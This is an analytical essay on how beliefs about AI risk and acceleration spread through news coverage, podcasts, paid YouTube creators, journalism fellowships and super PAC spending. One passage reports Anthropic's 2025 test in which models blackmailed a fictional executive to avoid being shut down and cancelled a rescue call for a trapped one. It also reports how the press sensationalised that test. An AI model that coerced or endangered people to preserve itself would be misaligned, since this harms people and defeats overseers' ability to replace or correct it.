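By 2025 another warning from worried experts was no longer very newsworthy, and the next successes in getting press coverage took other forms. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published *AI 2027*, which narrates the near future month by month, like a novel. In it, AI systems take over AI research, two governments race each other, and readers choose between an ending in which the machines kill everyone and one in which people slow down in time. The New York Times covered it the same day.

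Kokotajlo's history helped AI 2027 attract coverage, because newspapers could present him as an insider who had risked his own money to speak. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors to its site in the first few weeks, according to its authors, and in May Vice-President Vance told a New York Times columnist that he had read it. The title also gave journalists a date, though a slightly misleading one. It was the year the authors thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028.

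*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025. Publishing a book reliably gets an old argument into the papers, because it creates an occasion for interviews and gives editors a reason to commission reviews. Some of the reviews were scathing, but even those exposed readers to the book's thesis, because the title states it. First-week sales put the book on the New York Times bestseller list. MIRI had asked its supporters to preorder copies, as authors commonly do, so the ranking partly reflects people whom Yudkowsky and Soares had persuaded long before.

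*The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas in March. Roher, who had won an Academy Award for a film about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, approaches AI as a non-expert who is about to become a father. He asks people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance and the heads of several AI companies what kind of world his child will live in. The subtitle, *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, combines the two beliefs in one word. Unlike the letters and the book, the film gives the optimists a substantial part.

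Accelerationists never had an equivalent of the extinction statement. Reporters noticed them mainly through Andreessen's manifesto, the fight over OpenAI's board and the unmasking of Beff Jezos. Accelerationists may have needed a campaign less, because readers already get part of their case from business stories that report a new product and its maker's hopes for it.

### Seven articles in a hundred

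The events above were prominent, so readers may overestimate how much of the news they filled. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the best measurement in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with 1.2 million web addresses of English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, and tried to download 163,314 articles. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links reduced these to 42,853, from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

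A language model, GPT-4o, then read each article, picked out those that described an effect of AI and summarised every harm they mentioned. This produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 by hand to settle the categories, and the model sorted the rest. An article can mention several kinds of harm, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
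|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation, weaker journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination, breach of copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity, damage to self-esteem |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, help with weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control, AI that acts against human interests |
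| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, water use, mining for rare metals |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24% of those that reported a harm and less than 3% of the whole sample. Someone who read one randomly chosen article about AI every day would have come across extinction or loss of control about ten times a year.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles against 6.8%, and environmental risk less often, in 0.7% against 2.4%. Outlets with little political bias reported less on nearly every kind of risk. Existential risk had its highest regional share in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and its lowest in Africa. The left-right gap on existential risk is too small to make it a right-wing subject, and it may reflect the type of outlet as much as its politics,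 since some popular right-leaning titles are tabloids that favor dramatic headlines. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later paper on six countries, found a clearer division in the United States. Right-leaning outlets there put most emphasis on criminals and other malicious users, and left-leaning ones on social, economic and environmental damage.

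The 7.24% may not represent all AI coverage, because the researchers could read only 26% of the articles they wanted. The missing articles include much of the paywalled press, where several of the stories of 2023 and 2025 first appeared. If paywalled newspapers write more about superintelligence than free ones do, the true share is higher.

The model also made mistakes. It scored 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy across all categories, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. It put about 15% of the sample into a plainly wrong category. Missed mentions and false labels partly cancel out in the totals. Suppose the model catches 75% of real mentions of existential risk, and 65% of what it labels existential is correct. Its count would then be 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15, times the true number, and a measured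 7.24% would mean a true figure of about 6.3%. The error would have to be far larger to bring existential risk near the 50.6% for societal risks.

The figure is also an average over 34 months, 11 of them before ChatGPT, so coverage could have been heavy in May 2023 and very light in most other months. It gives a paragraph deep inside a local paper the same weight as a front-page story.

### A change in the tone of the news

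Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, using software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of labels that were warnings tripled.

Multiplying the shares by the monthly totals gives about 50 articles a month with language about danger before the release, and about 377 after it. Had the tone stayed the same, the growth in coverage alone would have raised the number to 317. Readers therefore met many more alarming articles mainly because they met many more articles about AI. (The paper's abstract gives the growth in coverage as tenfold, but its monthly averages support a little over sixfold, and even this may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which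 may favour recent ones.)

Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from everyday problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This category would include both mentions of extinction and politicians' vague references to "the risks of AI".

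The comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect on the news from the campaigners' effect. The paper's title credits the whole change to ChatGPT, though the text makes no formal claim about causes. The second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article, Hinton's resignation and the day of the extinction statement. When hundreds of sites report a single warning, their reports add to the warnings in the data.

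Research on a longer period suggests that the press also altered the idea it took up. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023, using software that groups words that occur in similar contexts. The closest words in a Twitter cluster that the researchers named "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent in newspapers, "X-risk Campaigns", had "campaign to stop", "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" among its closest words. Members of the Extropians' mailing list would recognise the ideas in the Twitter cluster. The newspaper cluster seems to combine superintelligence with the separate campaign against killer robots, and readers may well have confused the two.

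Accelerationism is much harder to find in the data. Anthis and colleagues list a newspaper topic called "Acceleration", but its closest words include "accelerated" and "postpandemic", which suggests articles about businesses buying software faster after Covid. The software did not pick out an accelerationist movement, but in interviews with people who work in AI, whether to slow development down or speed it up emerged as one of three main debates.

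Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues gave accelerationism a place of its own in a 2024 article for *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), they distinguish four narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images:

- Future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly extinction.
- Developers should move fast, because the benefits are large and the risks minimal. The article calls this the "effective accelerationist" narrative.
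- The harms that matter are those already happening, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access.
- Governments should deal with present and future risks together.

Gilardi and colleagues also found that 46% of news articles about generative AI were negative and that positive coverage declined in 2023. The 46% measures tone, and articles about deepfakes and extinction both count as negative, so it can't be divided among the narratives. The scheme also has no obvious place for a sceptic such as LeCun. This matters because a reporter balancing a prediction of doom could quote either him or an accelerationist, and the choice would give readers very different ideas of what the argument is about.

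João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found less simple enthusiasm than critics of the press had led them to expect. Reporters at all three papers treated AI's effects as uncertain but its arrival as unavoidable, an assumption that the risk and acceleration camps often share. All three papers also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, comparisons similar to those in the extinction statement. These comparisons can also make AI seem less inevitable, since governments have negotiated limits on both nuclear weapons and emissions.

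### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The academic studies only examine coverage up to 2024. CARMA, a firm that monitors the media for companies and sells public relations advice, has counts for later coverage. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarises an analysis of 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 2025, and *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers another 6,006 from January to June 2026.

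| | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a positive tone | 57% | 47% |
| Articles with a negative tone | 13% | 28% |
| Mentions of opportunities, as a share of opportunities and risks together | 72% | 67% |
| Anthropic's share of coverage of AI companies | 4% | 17% |
| Dario Amodei's share of coverage of AI leaders | 4% | 17% |

Negative coverage more than doubled, but fear of extinction doesn't seem to have been the reason. "AI as an existential threat" is one of the 16 narratives CARMA tracks, but it wasn't among the four most common in early 2026. Those were that AI is a productivity miracle, that it needs guardrails, that it is a trusted partner and that countries are in an arms race over it. Sanchis attributes the more negative tone to war, cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits and jobs. The most prominent risk in 2025 was AI operating without meaningful human oversight.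 This is related to the fear of losing control of AI, but it could equally describe a bank that lets software refuse loans. Cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in 2026.

Amodei's rise in press coverage is the change most relevant to the spread of beliefs about AI risk. He warns of catastrophe more openly than most heads of AI companies, and he became the third most covered of them, after Musk and Altman. Sanchis attributes his rise to Anthropic's clashes with the American government over military uses of AI and export controls, though the company had already been talking about safety for years.

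CARMA analysed outlets in 37 markets for 2025 and 45 for 2026, so part of the change in its figures may come from the added markets. It assessed about 1,000 articles a month in both periods, which looks like a fixed sample, so the figures can't show whether total coverage grew. They also end before September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines.

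The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor called *AIM* that collects news reports of harm from AI. According to AIM, such incidents have been getting more attention but make up a shrinking share of all AI news. That total also includes the news about AI that companies' rivals, customers and investors produce every day. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper based on the monitor, sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes gain coverage relative to the others, some come and go, and some fade. A rise in concern about one danger is therefore poor evidence of a rise in concern about AI in general.

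### Panic or promotion?

People in the technology industry have long complained that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, cites research on the 
coverage alongside the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called it "sensationalised crap". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt similarly says that an "AI panic" in the press diverts attention from present harms. Nielsen accepts that such stories exist, but argues that the opposite problem is larger, because most coverage follows the industry's lead and repeats its claims without checking them.

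His main evidence is a 2018 study of the British media led by J. Scott Brennen. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies, most of which predate the generative AI boom, found that coverage mostly assessed AI positively and emphasized economics.

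Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles from three American newspapers in the year to June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious, and dealt more with what AI was doing at the time than with grand visions of the future. Articles were more positive when the only people they quoted were developers or sellers talking about their own products. This suggests that the choice of sources may affect the tone, but it is a correlation, and a reporter who already likes a product may be less inclined to look for a critic. A simple remedy is for editors to make sure that someone with nothing to sell is also interviewed.

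Industry executives still made up more than half of the leading commentators on AI in the first half of 2026, by CARMA's count. Chief executives accounted for 30% and other senior executives for 25%, compared with 22% for regulators and 14% for academics. Articles that quoted chief executives were more positive than those that quoted any other group.

The two complaints can be reconciled. The counts support Nielsen about most of the news, since a typical article reports a product or an investment and existential risk is a minor theme. Critics of the panic are mostly talking about a few stories that many people saw. None of these studies weights articles by how many people read them, so they can't rule out that a few dozen articles about extinction mattered more than thousands about office software.

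The complaints also overlap, because the industry has been a leading source of the alarm. Three of the most powerful executives in AI signed the extinction statement, and Hinton had just left Google. A reporter who covered the statement was both giving space to a warning of catastrophe and following the industry's lead. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI mentioned both danger and leaders, including executives, more often. So a newspaper that relied less on companies might print fewer predictions of doom as well as fewer promises of abundance.

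Each side thinks reporters fail to say who benefits. Nielsen wants them to test what companies say about their own products, while Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that reporters rarely name the billionaires who fund work on existential risk. Magalhães argues that newspapers have served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to those who want to resist it altogether. That would include DAIR, but also Yudkowsky and Soares.

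## What do podcasts, newsletters and video creators carry, and who pays them?

Podcasts, newsletters and video channels have been important in spreading beliefs about both AI risk and AI acceleration, and people on both sides now pay to get their message onto them. A news article needs an event to report and leaves little room for an argument about where AI is heading. A podcast host can spend three hours on one argument, even in a week without news, and many listeners come back for the host whatever the subject.

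### Three hours for one argument

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, hosts one of the biggest interview podcasts, which had more than four million YouTube subscribers by 2025. He interviewed Yudkowsky for over three hours in March 2023, the day after Time published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, and interviewed Verdon for almost as long that December. In Time, Yudkowsky had room to say that everyone would die and what governments should do about it. On the podcast, he could also explain why he thinks researchers will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, and Fridman could interrupt when he didn't follow the argument. Verdon had time to explain his ideas about thermodynamics as well as his politics.

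Fridman is a gentle interviewer, which helps guests finish a thought but also lets them present themselves favorably. A few days before Yudkowsky's episode, Sam Altman told Fridman it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" of AI. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt includes this in a list of remarks that she argues made OpenAI's products seem powerful because Altman sounded afraid of them.

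Dwarkesh Patel has a smaller and more technical audience, with about a million YouTube subscribers in 2025. He published a long conversation with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander the day *AI 2027* came out, and he has also interviewed the heads of Microsoft and Meta. He has publicly changed his mind about timelines. In mid-2025 he argued that AGI was not right around the corner, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. Listeners who had trusted him as a relative sceptic would probably take that forecast more seriously than the same one from a stranger.

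It is hard to say which side Patel's show helps. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for the charity Manifund, ranked AI safety channels by value for money. He argued about whether to include Patel with a colleague who thought the channel reached important people. Abramovitch explains in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that he left Patel out because few of the episodes seemed to be about safety and nobody he asked to name an AI safety YouTuber had named Patel.

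Newsletters also cover subjects at length. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten has well over 100,000 subscribers. It succeeded his earlier blog, which sent many readers to LessWrong and which Altman told the New York Times in 2021 was essential reading among people "inventing the future". Ross Douthat, a columnist at that paper, has cited Alexander's work, and J. D. Vance mentioned one of his essays, though not one about AI, to Joe Rogan in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz writes weekly summaries of AI news, often longer than 10,000 words, for people who want to miss nothing. He has also responded to an episode of a rival podcast claim by claim.

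That podcast was *All-In*, the best-known show that investors run themselves. One of its four hosts, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025 and kept appearing on the show. That July it co-hosted the Washington summit at which Trump presented his AI plan and signed three executive orders. Andreessen's firm has its own podcasts. People on these shows mostly argue for faster AI development by talking about companies, markets and competition with China, and seldom mention entropy.

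A friendly show also lets a guest air a suspicion before anyone has evidence for it. The fund manager Gavin Baker told the hosts of *All-In* that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding what seemed to be a campaign against American data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the idea caught on quickly among Silicon Valley's wealthy, although they couldn't directly link their projects' opponents to China. It adds that there is some Chinese influence in the debate.

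### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Shorter videos usually require less attention from viewers, and the size of their audience depends heavily on the title. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. At an event in Berkeley, he told other creators about a video he had made on an Anthropic experiment. The video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

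Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of the email at a fictional firm. In the best-known test, a model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, did so in 96% of runs. In another test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time.

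Spartz took "murder" from the second test, but someone who saw only the title would probably think an AI had tried to kill a real person. The executive was fictional, and the researchers had designed the scenario so that a harmful act was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. They called the second test contrived and said they had seen no sign of such behaviour in real use. The new title also left out the blackmail result, which was the paper's main finding.

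The same experiment appears in *The AI Doc*. Roher asks whether anybody taught the model to blackmail people, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, replies that it learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, calls this misleading, because the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got the result. Ladish is right in the narrow sense that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the set-up matters, as Weiss-Blatt argues. A test like this can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but the 96% figure doesn't show how often it would happen in an office.

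Spartz changed the title but not the video, which makes this close to an experiment on audiences. But YouTube might have started to recommend the video more for other reasons, and we have only his account of what happened. Freethink recounts a similar result at the Guardian, where a writer's article on the worst cases for AI drew five times as many readers as the same writer's article on the best cases. Spartz has since moved towards fictional accounts of how AI might take over. He told the creators in Berkeley that stories about disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

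### Paying for the warning

For about a decade, donors who feared superintelligence spent most of their money on persuading elite institutions. Some campaigners now want to reach everybody else, and have found this much easier to do through established creators than through their own channels. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own YouTube channel. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million.

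Each of those two videos therefore had at least 200 times as many views as ControlAI's entire channel. Green's audience had come to trust him over many years of videos about other sciences, and ControlAI could not have earned that trust through better editing. He doesn't share his sponsor's alarm, though. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but takes the other views seriously and wants his audience to hear them. On his personal channel, without a sponsor, he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

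The Frame Fellowship supports creators who already have followers. About a dozen people took part in the eight-week programme that ended with the Berkeley event, including former climate campaigners and someone who used to make videos about romance novels. The fellowship required 60% of what they posted in those weeks to be about AI's effects on society. The rule left the conclusions to the fellows, who could meet it with videos about automation at work that never mentioned extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI and jobs. But the quota still changes what a creator's followers see, and they may attribute the change to the creator's own growing interest.

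The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator. The accelerator's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The institute can easily afford this because it received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021, according to Freethink.

Creators also have to stop using the field's jargon. Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, told the Berkeley audience that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to people outside the field. He practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that they wanted to hear more when he told them, "I think we might all die." King's advice on LessWrong to drop "p(doom)" was similar, though much less blunt.

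### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch has made the most detailed public estimate of what donors get for this money. He complained that effective altruists measure the cost of saving a life in great detail but hardly ever do such sums for AI safety, and proposed a unit for comparing videos, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes that people spent watching. Qa weights the audience. It is 1 for a random person and higher for people who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Qf measures how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say.

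In an invented example, a ten-minute video gets 300,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, which makes a million viewer-minutes. If the video cost $25,000, that is 40 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the audience has a weight of 4 and the other two weights are 1, the figure rises to 160 weighted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch found that good safety video channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. By his estimate, a dollar spent on YouTube or Super Bowl advertising buys about 8 ordinary minutes. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10. Safety videos therefore seem to be perhaps 20 to 40 times as cost-effective as advertising.

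Much of that gap comes from the weights. Abramovitch put Miles's total costs at about $1 million and his audience's viewing at 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 unadjusted minutes per dollar. That is four times what a dollar of advertising buys, rather than 40 times. The weight for Miles's audience was 12, partly because several people told Abramovitch that they owed their careers in AI safety to Miles's videos. They may well be right, but people who work in the field are the most likely to say so.

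The raw data are also uncertain. One video maker commented that Abramovitch had got the viewing time for his short videos wrong by a factor of ten and had overstated his costs threefold. With his own numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389. He also thought that people watch about 12% of a long podcast, not the 33% Abramovitch had assumed, and that some podcasts had inflated their views with paid promotion. Abramovitch had asked for corrections and described the work as a first attempt.

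Mox, which planned a three-month fellowship for twenty video makers, pitched it as "attention arbitrage", using a similar estimate of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Manifund was also considering a creator fellowship at Mox, so the people who had calculated that these videos were cheap were thinking of funding more of them. An accelerationist could use the same formula with the sign of Qm reversed, because Abramovitch's example of a message worth −1 is "accelerate AI as fast as possible". Because the unit counts minutes of attention, someone who watches for ten minutes and comes away unconvinced adds as much to the total as someone who changes career.

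### Stipends for journalists

Donors who worry about AI also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains journalists and places them in newsrooms for nine months. Its 2026 fellowship offers $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for people with at least five years' experience. Earlier fellows have worked at the Guardian, Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the organisation's funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The list also includes Alexander's grants programme, so a newsletter that readers pay for has helped to fund reporters at other outlets.

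The arrangement caused a quarrel in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped fund the reporter's fellowship, according to a Semafor story summarized in Roush (2025), *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*. NBC had disclosed the connection alongside the article, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell says in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funders and what its fellows write.

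A firewall of that kind protects the articles but doesn't affect who gets to write them. Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, not for their opinions. Yet in its call for 2025 applicants, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described the ideal candidate as someone "concerned about the potential risks" of advanced AI. It also told people who wanted to reduce those risks that journalism was a neglected career. For 2026, it asked instead for people who were "thinking deeply" about AI's implications. An editor could reasonably hire someone from either group, but a donor who selects worried reporters can influence coverage without telling them what to write.

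The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks another part of Tarbell's work, its grants for individual articles. The grants average more than $7,600 and can reach $20,000. These rates are generous, but a three-month investigation can easily cost that much. The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, who is also a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group linked to Sacks.

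AI companies also fund newsroom fellowships. OpenAI says it developed a programme with the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity, and that Microsoft joined it. The fellows help local papers use AI in their business. They don't report on AI, so the programme poses less risk to coverage than a donor paying a reporter's stipend, but it gives the papers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which the institute owns, was among the first papers to take part.

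### Paying for speed

The money on the accelerationist side is mostly political. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and a plan to oppose policies that "stifle innovation". Its donors have since given $125 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). They include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and Andreessen's firm and its founders. Public First Action, which wants stricter safety rules, opposes Leading the Future and has received $40 million from Anthropic.

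| Who is paying | Sum | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month, planned | Videos and other digital content about AI risk |
| Anthropic | $40 million, given | Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules |
| Leading the Future's donors | $125 million, given | Candidates who favour light regulation |
| Build American AI | About $50 million, in hand | Advertisements for data centres and for national instead of state rules |
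| Innovation Council Action | $100 million, planned | Pro-industry campaigning in the 2026 elections |
| Meta | About $65 million, expected | A separate super PAC for state elections |

The last two figures come from Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. A total would be misleading because the column mixes gifts with plans, and these groups also give money to each other. Still, at its planned rate, the Future of Life Institute would take about a century to spend as much on creators as Leading the Future's donors gave in little more than a year.

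Much of the political money has done nothing to spread beliefs about AI. Most of Leading the Future's spending goes to two other super PACs, one for each party. One of them praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, while the other called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs on Anthropic's side did much the same. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. The donors were trying to choose legislators, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind about the technology.

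The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went on contested races in November, and suggests that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred Public First from spending Anthropic's donations on elections. Public First Action has nevertheless passed more than $24 million to super PACs. Other donors, whom it doesn't have to name, may have supplied that money.

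Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, does talk about AI. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, and its leaders promised to challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the group had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, collects its slogans, including some about beating China, some about a "more inclusive economy", and a post saying that data centres "are not evil". Ecarma objects to the group's claim that the construction jobs are not temporary, pointing out that even a large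 data centre typically needs fewer than 200 permanent staff.

Build American AI's campaign reaches many people who have never heard of e/acc, and it gives them ordinary reasons, such as jobs and national pride, to want AI built quickly. Its messages don't sound like Beff Jezos, and it asks for one set of national rules, whereas accelerationists would presumably prefer fewer rules of any kind.

Build American AI says that more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters have signed up. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking for people's contact details, or roughly a dollar per supporter. The advertisements had 10 to 12 million views, or about 20 per dollar. If each view lasted 15 seconds, as Abramovitch assumes for YouTube, the group bought five minutes of attention per dollar, slightly less than his estimate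 for advertising in general. Brad Carson, who helps to lead Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". Transformer also has an interest, since it is a project of the Tarbell Center.

Some influencers appear to be paid to promote the AI industry without telling their followers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced shortened links in X posts through a tracking address that Urban Legend, a marketing firm, appears to use to pay influencers by the click. More than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. Only three of the articles were cautious about the technology. Most of the posts gave no sign of payment, but one of the exceptions named Build American AI.

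The links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but weaker evidence of who hired it. Nobody has established who did for most of the campaigns, and the firm declined to comment. Not all the campaigns helped the whole industry, because a common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke". Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies.

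AI companies also pay creators openly to advertise products. Microsoft and Google have paid some of them $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, according to a CNBC report that Aftermath summarises, and Anthropic sponsors creators too. In August 2026 OpenAI took a group of influencers on a summer-camp-themed trip in the Hudson Valley to try out a new work tool. Their followers and other creators criticised the resulting videos, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. Someone who watches many videos about handy software may start to think of AI as helpful and normal, even though the videos contain no argument for building superintelligence.

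### The charge of manufactured opinion

Weiss-Blatt has argued since 2023 that a small group of rich donors created the alarm about AI, which she called "panic-as-a-business" that spring. At the end of the year, in Techdirt's *2023*, she counted half a billion dollars that effective altruist funders had given to work on existential risk since 2014. Her later total is over $1 billion. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that received the money, and concludes that they are a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. The Future of Life Institute's $500,000 grant to the Center for Humane Technology supports her argument especially well, because it was partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk.

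Sacks used her research to make a political accusation in November 2025. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI and said "propaganda money" had changed the debate. His evidence was a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

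The survey doesn't establish Sacks's claim. China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect people's answers about a new technology, including what they can safely tell a pollster. The same survey found figures of about 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where Weiss-Blatt's donors have spent far less. Much of the $1 billion also went to technical research that the public never sees. If the donors were trying to buy public opinion, they got little for their money, because the fears people mention most are not the ones they paid for. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and their jobs.

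Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim is stronger, because a few donors did fund a large share of the organisations that warn about extinction. She advises reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. Coefficient Giving, the largest of the donors, replied to Sacks that it believes in technological progress and supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. That may be true, but it doesn't address how much of the funding comes from a few donors.

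Campaign Legal Center makes the same charge against the industry. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that hide their donors, and says that this money drowns out ordinary voters. The report treats "Big AI" as a single interest, although Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future have been paying to defeat each other's candidates. Its complaint about secrecy applies to both sides, because Build American AI and Public First Action are the same type of nonprofit and neither has to publish a list of donors.

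Some people who worry about AI think money has distorted their own side. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, and rival companies say the rules AI safety campaigners want would favour Anthropic. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money behind the two camps has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

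Disclosure is the easiest defence to check. NBC's readers could see who paid the reporter and take that into account, while most people who saw the Urban Legend posts had no way to see who was paying. The journalism fellowships do much better on disclosure than the undisclosed influencers, and the political groups on both sides do badly.

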